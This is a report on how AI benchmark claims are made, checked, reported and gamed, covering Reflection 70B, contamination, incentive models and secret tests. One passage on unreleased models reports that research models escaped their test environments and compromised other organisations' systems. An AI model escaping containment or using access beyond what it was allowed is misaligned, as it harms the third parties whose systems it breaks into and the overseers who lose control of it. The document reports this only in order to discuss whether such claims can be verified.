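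The method has practical limits for someone checking a published score. It requires permission to train the model, which rules out many commercial ones, and the largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. It is also expensive, since the study needed 1,464 trained models. As Zhang points out, ordinary tests show which model works best immediately, while equal practice shows which one adapts best to new data. Ordinary tests are therefore more relevant to a customer who will use a model exactly as it comes.

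The choice of practice data also affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. An evaluator's choice of practice data could therefore favour one model over another.

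Wang and Heckel have each model practise on the benchmark's own questions, mostly without the answers, so they need no separate practice data. The model first learns the format from a single question with its answer. It then attempts the other questions many times, and the training rewards it for matching its own most common answer. Practising on the test questions could inflate the score, so they also had models practise on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The two scores were almost the same.

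The results suggest that many reported advances came largely from practice. Several research groups had given Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, extra training in reasoning. In the groups' own reports, the new versions beat the original by 27 points on average. After equal practice, the gap almost disappeared. Versions that had learned from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead, so some of the improvement was real. Rerunning the benchmark would have confirmed the published scores, and practice can explain them without contamination or dishonesty. These are small research models, and the result may not apply to commercial ones.

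### Accurate scores that mislead

A claim can pass every step of the check and still mislead a buyer. In October 2026 Meta introduced two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 on its Intelligence Index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Both results can be right, because Meta's claim covered only agent tasks, while the index combines many kinds of work and the 44 doesn't apply to Muse Wonder Full. Even if every figure in Meta's announcement was correct, a buyer who read "state of the art" as "the best model available" would have been wrong about Muse Wonder, which scored 21 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on the index.

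A broad index can also miss differences between models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. But in Epoch's hand-graded test on its staff's own work, Astra averaged 65% of the standard for employees, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models tended to settle for their first attempt, reuse existing ideas and miss the most important findings. These faults would not lower scores on most benchmarks, because most benchmarks ask for a single answer that a program can check.

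The hand-graded result is also limited, because the tasks came from one research organisation and the staff who graded them set the standard. A law firm might rank the models differently. It could use the same method with its own tasks, but it would need a fair number. With 20 pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error for a model that passes half is 11 points, so a gap as large as the one Epoch found could easily be due to chance.

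## How scores turn into press coverage, sales and investment

Most people read a developer's score in a launch-day news story, before anyone outside the company has tested the model, and never see it next to an outside score. Within six days in September 2024, the developer of Reflection 70B made a striking claim about the model's performance, the press repeated it, outsiders failed to reproduce it, and the developer apologised.

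### Reflection 70B, day by day

Matt Shumer runs HyperWrite, also known as OthersideAI, a start-up that makes a writing assistant. On 5 September he released Reflection 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that he said could notice and correct its own mistakes. He called it the world's top open-source model. Davison reports in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* that Shumer also claimed it outscored GPT-4o in every test he had run and was far ahead of Llama 3.1 405B, a model almost six times its size.

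VentureBeat (2024) published a story the same day, which began "There's a new king in town". It credited many of the claims to Shumer but stated without attribution that the model "has been rigorously tested across several benchmarks". The only outside testing it mentioned was its own brief trial of the online demo. On Friday morning, before its message changed, Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false* called Reflection "the new leading open-source model". Tom's Guide's *Reflection is a new AI model* reported that it was already outperforming GPT-4o in early benchmarks. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) also began as a launch story but was more careful, calling it unlikely, though not impossible, that a small start-up had found a training method that the big companies had overlooked.

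VentureBeat later reported that the first contrary result came on Saturday 7 September. Artificial Analysis had tested the files that Shumer had put on Hugging Face, and they did worse than the Llama model he had started from. According to Air Street Press, an investor's newsletter, Artificial Analysis also gave other models the special instructions that supposedly produced Reflection's gains, and they had no effect.

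Shumer said that something had gone wrong with the upload and that the public files were a mixture of several models. Artificial Analysis then got access to a private version. It performed well, though not as well as Shumer had claimed, and the firm could not verify which model it was testing. The firm's statement, which Enigrand copied in *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*, adds that newer public files did significantly worse than the private version. Meanwhile, users found signs that the private service was sometimes passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on Sunday one of them publicly accused Shumer of fraud.

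VentureBeat put a correction above its launch story on Monday at 11:02 a.m. Eastern time, about two days after the contrary result. Techzine corrected its story on Tuesday morning, nearly four days after publishing it. Tom's Guide covered the accusations in a separate article, *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI*. Readers who find its first article through a search may never see the second. On Tuesday evening Shumer apologised and said he had got ahead of himself.

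VentureBeat later said it had accepted Shumer's figures because it lacked the time and resources to run benchmarks, and because most developers it had covered had been honest. This is understandable, since few newsrooms can run benchmarks. But Artificial Analysis had a result in two days, and a story that waited for it would have been right. By then some customers could already use the model, because OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, was offering it despite early doubts.

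The corrections probably reached fewer people than the launch stories did, but nobody seems to have counted.

### The developer's explanation

About a month after the launch, Sahil Chaudhary published an explanation and a new set of scores. His company, Glaive, had supplied the training data. Shumer had invested in Glaive, which he did not mention when he released the model. VentureBeat printed both sets of scores:

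| Benchmark | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA (science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% |

Chaudhary blamed a bug in the evaluation code that had mishandled responses from an outside service and inflated some scores, notably on MATH and GSM8K. The corrected GSM8K score is only about four percentage points lower, but the number of wrong answers rises from about 10 to about 60 out of roughly 1,300 problems.

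Faulty files explain the weak results outsiders measured better than the bug does. Artificial Analysis had found that Reflection only matched the older Llama 3 on MMLU, but Chaudhary's MMLU score rose rather than fell after he fixed the bug. He admitted that he and Shumer had not checked whether other people could easily download and run the model. He denied that the private service had used Claude, although he could reproduce some of the strange answers that had made users suspect it.

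He also released the model, its training data and the evaluation code so that outsiders could check the new scores. Some sceptics replied that a month was long enough to train a new model that fitted his story. Outsiders can check the October scores by rerunning the October files, but they can't use those files to establish which model people were using in September.

### When outside results arrive at launch

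The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 went differently, because outside results arrived within days and largely supported the developer's numbers. Readers who saw the results from ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis would have concluded that Astra excelled at one kind of game in one set-up but had not improved much overall. The number behind the headline about "the AGI test" was accurate, but people who saw only that headline would have inferred a much greater advance.

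A third-party evaluator's score is sometimes the news itself. In August 2026, Willison (2026) put in the heading of a blog post the 52 points that Artificial Analysis had given Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model from Alibaba. The score matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point below those of two Chinese models roughly 28 and 63 times the size of the Qwen model. He called the Qwen model "truly astonishing".

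Like Reflection, this small model apparently kept up with much larger ones, but readers could believe its score without trusting Alibaba. They had less reason to assume that it would be as useful as Luna in practice, because Alibaba could have trained it on tasks like those in the index, many of which are public.

### What share prices and interest rates show

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured how the stock market responds to new models. They used OpenRouter's records from January 2024 to April 2026 to track weekly growth in AI use, counting tokens, spending and users. They estimated how closely each listed company's share price moved with that growth, then compared the most exposed companies with the least exposed around 29 releases by frontier developers and 36 other releases.

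Over the five days around a frontier release, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed by 1.7 percentage points. Adjusting for other known influences on share prices reduced the difference to 0.9 points, which was only weakly significant. The response to other releases was smaller. The most exposed companies also outperformed in weeks without a frontier release, by an average of 0.34 points a week, compared with 0.60 points a week over the whole period.

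Investors therefore seem to care about frontier releases, but the study can't separate the effect of benchmark scores from that of the new prices, new features and heavy publicity that also come with a launch. It also couldn't measure how a good score affects the value of OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither company was publicly traded at the time.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of scores, but on interest rates. He looked at US government bonds in the 15 trading days before and after 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed-model releases and rose by about as much around open-weight releases. He found no meaningful difference in these changes between models with high and low Arena ratings, or between models near the frontier and those further behind.

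This is weak evidence that scores don't matter. Many other things move bond yields over six weeks, and 47 releases are a small sample. Björkegren also took all his ratings from a single day in August 2025, so some differed from the ratings traders saw when the models came out. Bond yields reflect expectations about the whole economy, which one company's rating would hardly change even if it brought that company billions.

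The evidence on investment in AI developers themselves is anecdotal. In *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* (2025), Reiter wrote that leaderboard positions were "worth real money (especially from investors)", but gave no figures. Branford and Kraft argue that high scores bring prestige, trust and downloads, and that these rewards increasingly go to rich companies, but they don't measure this either. A proper study would need to compare developers with similar products and different scores, which is hard because investors also see private sales figures that researchers don't.

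### Whether rank brings users

Customers may choose a model because of its benchmark rank, or they may try several models and keep the best, which will often be a highly ranked one. A developer gains customers by gaming the benchmark in the first case, but gains very little in the second.

OpenRouter's customers can easily switch between models. According to Borri and colleagues, the average account uses more than five models, and 70% of users buy from at least two developers. But these customers are unusually sophisticated, and OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use. A company that signs a yearly contract for all its staff can't switch as easily, so published scores may matter more to it.

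*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) combined OpenRouter's records with Arena's ratings. Over time, more models competed closely at the top of the leaderboard, and use spread across more developers. Developers also kept their particular strengths, for example in certain subjects. This is consistent with customers increasingly choosing a model for the task instead of taking the one ranked first. But many other things changed over the same period, including prices, so these trends don't show that rank attracts users.

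Price also matters. Björkegren cites research on one marketplace where the share of open models varied with their ability and price relative to closed ones. He also cites estimates that open models cost 70–90% less than closed models of equal measured ability. Customers who looked only at scores and prices would almost never buy a closed model, yet many do. They may value reliability or convenience, or have found that equal scores don't mean equal usefulness.

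Noise in Arena's rankings makes it possible to measure the effect of rank on user growth. When two models are almost equally good, luck often decides which one ranks higher. A researcher could collect many such pairs and check whether the higher-ranked models gained more users in the following weeks. If they did, rank itself would be attracting users.

### What is known about the press

Evidence about how journalists handle benchmark scores is mostly anecdotal too. Reiter reports that a journalist told him the media want numbers that are easy to interpret. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, says mathematicians worry about claims that company publicity amplifies and mass media repeat uncritically. The launch stories about Reflection in VentureBeat and The Decoder partly fit that complaint, because neither quoted anyone except Shumer. But two stories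 about one unusual model are weak evidence about the press as a whole. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates the media but assumes what they find newsworthy.

Researchers could run a better study without much difficulty by collecting the first day's stories about a hundred model launches, counting how many cited an outside test, and checking a month later how many of the stories with wrong scores carried a correction.

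### Which claims need no trust in the developer

Reporters on a deadline can't test a model, but they can work out who could. The answer depends on the kind of claim.

| Claim | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A score on a downloadable model | The score, using the same files | What the training data contained |
| A score on a model that runs on the developer's servers | The score, while the service stays the same | Which model is answering, and what its training data contained |
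| A computer-checked proof | Every step of the proof | How the model found it, and how much people helped |
| A score on an unreleased model | Nothing | Everything |

Outsiders could download Reflection's public files, so they refuted the claim about them in two days. The private version was only available through a server, and Artificial Analysis never established what it had tested. Shumer also promised a larger model, Reflection 405B, for the following week. VentureBeat reported that it was expected to outperform even the best closed models, a claim outsiders had no way to test.

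A score that outsiders can check deserves some trust even before anyone has checked it, because a developer that exaggerates is likely to be caught. This argument has limits, since Reflection's developer made its claim despite the prospect of quick exposure. Outsiders also can't check an advertised score if the developer releases a different version of the model, as Meta did with Llama 4.

Proofs are different because anyone can check them with a program if they are written in a formal language such as Lean. The program checks that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules, so it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a famous company, a student or a model that nobody else can use. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the press release. If a company announces a theorem about all fluids but the formal statement covers only a special case,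 the program will still accept a valid proof of that case.

People can learn little about an AI system from a proof it found, even a perfect one. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but the methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later, according to Scientific American. Readers could be sure the proofs were correct long before they could judge how much a customer might gain from such a system.

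Claims about unreleased models are the hardest to check. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August 2026 editorial in *Science*, the security researcher Thorsten Holz argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

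Companies rarely invent embarrassing incidents, so their incident reports are easier to believe than a record score from an unreleased model. The reports still partly serve the companies' interests, since a story about a model that broke into other systems also advertises its abilities. The bigger problem is that when a company reports three incidents, outsiders can't tell whether it had three or thirty. Companies can partly fill this gap by inviting in outside evaluators, as OpenAI and others have done, but only if the evaluators can publish what they find.

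### Famous problems as benchmarks

AI companies have a good commercial reason to announce solutions to famous mathematical problems. Such a problem works as a one-question benchmark. No model can have memorised the answer, a computer can check the proof, and newspaper readers understand that many clever people have failed to solve it. In September 2026, soon after OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, 25 winners of the Fields Medal objected to this use of mathematics. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) describes their alarm as widespread among mathematicians.

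The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but their declaration says that companies' push to solve problems "as a benchmark" harms mathematics. Tao, one of the signatories, published the declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). In the past, solving a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution, sometimes for decades, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They fear that companies will mass-produce answers faster than anyone can learn from them, and complain that rushed announcements often leave no time to explain new methods or credit earlier work.

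A benchmark can lose its meaning even when nobody cheats and every answer is correct. A company gets publicity when it solves a problem but little for the years of explanation that follow, so a company that wants publicity has an incentive to move straight on to the next problem.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) reports that more than 7,000 people had signed by 18 September. One of the responses is by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who thinks the objections "will not age well". He points out that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding. They came to accept computer-assisted proofs and arguments thousands of pages long that no single person can fully absorb. He says AI solutions may likewise need many mathematicians to interpret them.

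Nguyen is probably right that mathematicians will learn to work with such proofs. But many people will have to do that work, and the medallists complain partly that companies take the credit for the answer and leave this work to others. The Next Web's report on the Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement by mathematicians, quotes its advice to policymakers, "Don't believe the hype." That advice is too blunt for computer-checked proofs, which deserve to be believed, but it is reasonable for claims about what a proof implies for a company's other products.

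### Sound claims that nobody tests

Ignoring small developers because of Reflection would be the opposite mistake. Outside testers have limited time and mostly test models that people are already talking about. Shumer's exaggerations got him a free test within two days, while a developer who made a modest, accurate claim might have waited months. Reuel and colleagues found few second results in their large collection.

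The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download in January 2025. Borri and colleagues date the stock market's recognition of R1 to a week after its release. DeepSeek's claims were accurate at least on GPQA Diamond, where Epoch AI's score almost matched DeepSeek's own. It's not clear whether investors were responding to test results or to growing publicity, and a less remarkable model might never have received either.

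Research can also leave out lesser-known developers. Björkegren excluded Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and Tencent because their releases for English-speaking audiences had been less significant, although all four had models in Arena's top 50. This is reasonable in a study of American bonds, but it means a high rank didn't guarantee attention.

Suppose that unknown developers make 200 surprising claims, of which 10 are true. A journalist who ignores them all is right 95% of the time but misses every real advance. If an outside test passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, 9 true claims and 19 false ones will pass, so a claim that passes is still more likely to be false than true. A second test with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would leave about 8 true claims and 2 false ones. A journalist would then be justified in covering a claim that passed both tests, but not one that passed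 only the first.

Small developers can make these tests cheaper by releasing the model, the exact settings and its answer to each question at launch. Evaluators could also set aside a few places in each round for developers they have never tested and fill them by lottery. This would waste some effort on poor models, but developers would no longer need a sensational claim to get a test.

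## How outside testing changes the incentive to game benchmarks

The prospect of quick exposure didn't deter Reflection 70B's developer. For a developer that weighs the consequences, gaming pays when

*G* > *C* + *pL*

Suppose a developer would gain $10 million from a higher benchmark score, would spend $1 million on gaming the benchmark, and would lose $50 million if the gaming were exposed. At a 10% chance of exposure, the developer can expect to come out 10 − 1 − (0.1 × 50) = $4 million ahead. At 30%, it can expect to lose $6 million, and it breaks even at 18%.

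### What an evaluator can change

Evaluators have the most influence over the chance of exposure (*p*) and the cost of gaming (*C*). They can raise *p* by checking models with fresh or reworded questions, and *C* by keeping questions secret. They can also lower the gain from gaming (*G*) a little by publishing margins of error, so that a tiny lead attracts less attention. The loss from exposure (*L*) depends mostly on customers, journalists and investors, though an evaluator can add to it by removing a model from its ranking and explaining why.

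Some measures change more than one term. Ranking by mean win rate instead of a plain average forces a developer who games the benchmark to train on more tasks, which Gordienko and colleagues point out also makes detection more likely. On BIG-Bench Hard, the median model needed 13 tasks under a plain average and 22 under mean win rate. If each task carries a separate 1% chance of exposure, the total chance rises from 12% to 20%. With the figures above, gaming would be worthwhile under the plain average but not under mean win rate, even before counting the cost of the extra training.

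An evaluator can also make gaming easier. Singh and colleagues argued that Arena's policies did this by letting developers test many private variants and collect voters' prompts.

False accusations weaken deterrence. Suppose that a check exposes 30% of developers that game but also wrongly accuses 15% of honest ones, who lose the same $50 million. A developer that games expects a net loss of $6 million, while an honest one expects to lose $7.5 million, so gaming is again the better choice. Evaluators therefore have a practical reason, as well as an ethical one, to confirm their suspicions before publishing them.

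Exposure also deters gaming less when it comes late. Arena tested the downloadable Llama 4 soon after the launch, but LeCun's admission, which Branford and Kraft quote, came later. By the time such an admission appears, many customers have already chosen a model, and the developer may have a new one to sell.

### When every developer contaminates

A score is valuable mainly because it is higher than rivals' scores, so one developer's gaming affects the others. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, describe this as a game. They work at Inria, a French public research institute, where they built a family of French-English language models. Each developer in the game chooses a contamination level *c* between 0 and 1, which is the extent to which it puts benchmark data into training. Its payoff is

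*m*(*c* − *c̄*) − *αc* − *βp*(*c*) − *γ*

where *c̄* is the rivals' average contamination and *m* is the value of an edge over them. Contamination damages the model's general quality at a rate of *α*. The developer pays a penalty *β* if someone detects the contamination, which happens with probability *p*(*c*). The last term, *γ*, is a fixed cost that applies only if the developer contaminates at all.

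The rivals' contamination lowers a developer's payoff by the same amount whatever that developer does, so it can decide without guessing what they will do. If *m* is no greater than *α*, contamination never pays and nobody does it. If *m* is greater, a developer that contaminates goes on until a little more would add as much to the expected penalty as to the gain:

*βp*′(*c*\*) = *m* − *α*

It contaminates to this level, *c*\*, only if the result also covers the fixed cost:

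(*m* − *α*)*c*\* − *βp*(*c*\*) ≥ *γ*

All developers in the game face the same numbers, so if this condition holds, they all contaminate to the same level.

Suppose *m* is 10, *α* is 4, *β* is 10, *γ* is 0.5 and the chance of detection is *c*². The best level of contamination for each developer is then 0.3, which brings a gain of 0.9 before the fixed cost *γ*, so everyone contaminates. But nobody gets an edge, because all the scores rise together, and each developer ends up with −2.6, compared with 0 if nobody had contaminated. If the penalty *β* doubles to 20, the best level falls to 0.15 and the gain to 0.45, which no longer covers the fixed cost, so everyone stops.

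Real developers would probably not all stop at once, because they differ in how much they gain from a score and how much they fear exposure. The equation for *c*\* gives the best level of contamination only if the chance of detection rises faster and faster, as *c*² does. If that chance rises steeply at first and then levels off, a developer does best with either no contamination or as much as possible. Still, the example shows that honest developers have an interest in strict outside tests, which can free them from a contest that benefits none of them.

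Godey and colleagues think that *m* is probably greater than *α* today, because a lead on well-known benchmarks counts for more than how good a model's writing seems. They also know of no method that detects mild contamination with great confidence. Their own decision not to remove test questions from their training data supports the first point. They made it because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers had not removed such questions thoroughly. A company competing for customers has more reason to make the same choice than this publicly funded team, which gave its models away.

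Leaving the questions in also saves work, so *C* is negative for this kind of contamination. The contamination can also increase unintentionally. Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data for OLMo 2, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. Some matches were phrases too general to indicate a leak, but the software that selected good web pages for OLMo 2 seems to have contributed to the increase. In a test with 100,000 documents, it ranked every planted question from MMLU and GSM8K in the top 5%. A developer that kept only that top 5% would make leaked questions about 20 times as common in its data. Fear of exposure helps in such cases only if it leads the developer to check the data for leaked questions.

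The team deliberately trained some versions of its models on benchmark test sets, which made up as much as 75% of the training mix in one experiment. These versions achieved competitive scores but beat other open models only moderately, and the quality of their writing fell somewhat. The gain from contamination is therefore limited, at least for small models that have already had most of their training.

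### Why a secret draw rewards breadth

An evaluator can also discourage gaming without catching anyone, by making it hard for developers to know what to prepare for. Truong, Wang and colleagues study this in *Strategic Evaluation*, using a game between one evaluator and one developer. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer builds a model, and the evaluator then tests it. The developer wants a high score, while the evaluator wants a model that does well on everything users need, though neither knows all the tasks that matter.

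If the evaluator publishes a fixed test, work on any other task does not raise the developer's score. Suppose the developer can divide 100 days among ten tasks that are equally important to users, and its score on each task is ten times the square root of the days spent on it. If the published test covers two tasks, the developer spends 50 days on each and scores 71 on both. It scores 0 on the other eight, so the average across all ten is 14. If the developer instead believes the test could cover any of the ten, it spends ten days on each and scores 32 on all of them. Its test score falls from 71 to 32, but the average across the tasks users care about rises from 14 to 32.

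The evaluator could have only two of the ten tasks, as long as the developer doesn't know which. By keeping its test secret, an evaluator can get a developer to work on tasks that the evaluator has never thought of. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to users is small when the developer's beliefs about the test are close to what users need. But if a developer guesses that a secret test consists mostly of English multiple-choice questions, it will prepare for those.

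The proof that published tests fail shows only that, for any fixed published test, there is some set of user needs that it serves badly. It doesn't show that every such test does much harm. If skill at the published tasks carries over to other tasks, as it often does in programming, the loss may be small.

Secrecy wears off when the evaluator repeats the test, because the developer learns from each round what the evaluator tends to ask. Truong and colleagues show that the loss to users is at most

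4*Bm*/(*m* + *F*)

where *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task, *m* is the number of tasks the developer has seen and *F* is the number of tasks that exist. The fraction *m*/(*m* + *F*) is the weight that the developer gives to what it has seen, compared with what it believed at the start. With 1,000 tasks in existence and ten in each round, the limit rises as follows:

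| Rounds | Tasks seen | Largest possible loss by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.04*B* |
| 10 | 100 | 0.36*B* |
| 20 | 200 | 0.67*B* |
| 33 | 330 | 0.99*B* |
| 50 | 500 | 1.33*B* |

The last row is impossible, since users can't lose more than *B*. The formula is therefore uninformative once the developer has seen more than a third of all tasks, which would take about eight months on a weekly leaderboard. Before that point, it gives only an upper limit, and the real loss may be much lower. Truong and colleagues contradict their definition of *B* when they write that the loss approaches 4*B*.

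An evaluator can slow the leak by using fewer tasks in each round, but this makes the scores noisier. Truong and colleagues give a formula for the best number of tasks. If scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and the evaluator renews 10% of its test each round, the formula gives about three tasks out of 1,000. The standard error of a model's score would then be 17 points, far too large for a useful ranking. The formula gives equal weight to the noise (measured as variance) and the loss to users, but buyers choosing between closely matched models would want much less noise.

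### Who pays for new tasks

The better solution is to keep correcting the test. The evaluator looks for neglected abilities, for instance by collecting users' complaints, and adds tasks that test those abilities. The developer still learns what the test contains, but the test moves closer to what users need, so preparing for it does less harm. Truong and colleagues tried this in a simulation based on 48 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without corrections, the harm to users kept growing for 200 rounds. With corrections, the harm rose at first and then fell, and it fell further when corrections were faster.

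Corrections are slow in practice. According to Truong and colleagues, HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while other researchers produced hundreds a year. The obstacle was the work of adding benchmarks to the system.

Good tasks may become scarce too. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that a question is most useful when it is about as hard as the best models can manage. As models improve, fewer experts can write such questions, and the price rises faster and faster. A private benchmark maker also captures only part of the value of a good test. If it captures 20%, it stops investing when another dollar would still bring society five dollars of benefit. They conclude that governments or other public bodies should help pay for benchmarks. Their evidence that experts are becoming scarce comes from data supplied by micro1, a company where Esposito is chief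 economist, so a second source would be welcome. The argument about public benefit doesn't depend on those data.

### What competition adds

*Strategic Evaluation* analyzes only one developer, while *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyzes several. In the latter, a benchmark designer first decides how to test, and then the developers simultaneously choose how much to train their models in ways that help only on the benchmark. The designer wants the ranking to reflect each model's underlying quality, which nobody can observe, regardless of how much of this training the developers do.

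Evaluators could give all models equal practice before the test, the method that Zhang and Hardt tested elsewhere. If developers expected every evaluator to do this, they would have little reason to pay for their own practice. This would reduce *G* almost to nothing without detecting or punishing anyone, but only for models that evaluators are allowed to train.

The incentive to game a benchmark also depends on how much a small lead raises a developer's chance of winning. Raman and colleagues give an example with two developers in which a small lead matters so much that the contest never settles. When their models are level, one more unit of investment would raise a developer's chance of winning by 23 percentage points, at a cost equal in value to 10 points. Both invest, end up level again and face the same choice, until one would do better to give up. The other can then cut its spending,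 which gives the first a chance to overtake it. The example concerns investment in real ability, but the same logic applies to gaming. An evaluator can make small leads matter less by treating models as tied when the difference between them could be luck.

Raman and colleagues mainly ask whether a shared leaderboard makes models alike. In their theory, developers that turn money into abilities in the same way end up with similar models because they all respond to the same scores, while developers with different strengths can still build different models. An evaluator influences the outcome by choosing how much weight to give each ability.

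An analysis of Arena data from March 2024 to September 2026 found that developers tended to catch up in categories where they trailed, but some of their relative strengths and weaknesses persisted. It covered eight categories, such as mathematics and creative writing. When a developer was 10 points further behind the leader in a category, its next top model improved there by about 4.8 points more. Noise in the ratings could explain only a small part of this. The gap between the first and tenth models also fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. But 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. For example, Cohere's models were always better at creative writing than their overall strength would suggest.

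We would expect this pattern if developers work on whatever the leaderboard shows to be weak, but also if they ignore the leaderboard and weak areas are easier to improve. Raman and colleagues say their results don't establish that evaluation caused the pattern.

### A simulation that mostly leaves incentives out

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describes a simulation that comes closer to comparing public tests with secret ones. It has six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks, and runs for 40 simulated months. Language models play the developers, the regulator and the investors. The researchers, some of whom also wrote *Strategic Evaluation*, measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most closely match that benchmark.

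When all the benchmarks were secret instead of public, the gap narrowed on ten of them and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. It widened on those three in all ten runs. A version that used simple rules instead of language models gave nearly the same pattern.

The result depends on how the simulation represents secrecy. A secret benchmark rewards a slightly different mix of abilities from its public version. Scores on the clinical benchmark depend mainly on knowledge, but the secret version gives more weight to reasoning, which the simulated developers are better at. Scores therefore rise even though doctors get the same model as before. This could happen with a real benchmark whose hidden questions differ from its published description, though nobody has shown that it does.

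The simulation is a warning about badly matched secret questions, but it barely tests whether secrecy discourages gaming. In the version with simple rules, 93% to 96% of the change in the gaps came from scoring the same abilities differently. The effect of developers changing what they built was indistinguishable from zero on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. The simple rules did not let developers see which benchmarks were secret, and nobody prompted the language models to target the hidden ones.

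### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on outside testing comes from pollution audits of factories. Gujarat, in western India, requires many plants to hire private auditors to measure the plants' pollution and report it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

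Researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new auditing system. Under the old system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Under the new one, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures matched the repeat measurements.

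Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The same auditors also reported more accurately under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest people with honest ones.

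Besides providing better information, honest reports led plants to pollute less. When the researchers measured pollution themselves at the end of the study, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

The auditors' conflict of interest probably carries over to AI quite well, because evaluators that a developer picks and pays also depend on it for their next contract. AI evaluation could copy most of the remedy by paying evaluators from a shared fund, assigning them by lottery, and having a second evaluator repeat some of the tests. But the experiment changed these together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. An AI programme that adopted only the shared fund might achieve much less.

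The effect on the plants is harder to apply to AI developers. The plants couldn't refuse an audit and the regulator could shut them down, whereas benchmark tests are voluntary and a developer with a bad score loses at most some customers. A plant that could no longer buy a false report had little choice but to pollute less, while a developer can publish results from a different benchmark. Pollution is also easier to check, because a second technician can measure the same chimney, but a second evaluator who reruns a contaminated benchmark gets the same inflated score.

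### Before and after in AI

There seems to be no comparable evidence for AI. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that no natural experiment exists in which a set of benchmarks stayed the same while the policy on secret questions changed.

In a few cases, developers or evaluators changed their behaviour after a problem was exposed. The Olmo team fixed an overlap between its training data and a benchmark's test set, but it publishes its data and so invites such searches, so its response is a poor guide to how more secretive companies would behave. After Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 that differed from its public release, Arena banned such substitutions. A researcher could properly study the rule's effect by comparing how far ratings fell between the private test and the public release before and after the ban. Arena would have to cooperate, because only the developers receive the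 ratings from private tests.

An experiment would be better, and evaluators could run one without any developer's permission. They could take 40 public benchmarks, choose 20 at random and announce that they will write a fresh, matching set of questions for each of these after the next round of model releases. They would then quietly write fresh sets for the other 20 as well. If the announcement deters gaming, models should lose fewer points on fresh questions in the announced group. Suppose that the losses vary between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error of the difference between the groups would be

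4 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 1.3

points, so the experiment could detect an effect of about 3 or 4 points but would probably miss one of 1 point. It might also understate the effect, because a developer that cleans its training data for 20 benchmarks may clean it for all 40. The main expense would be writing the questions.

### The outside index as the new target

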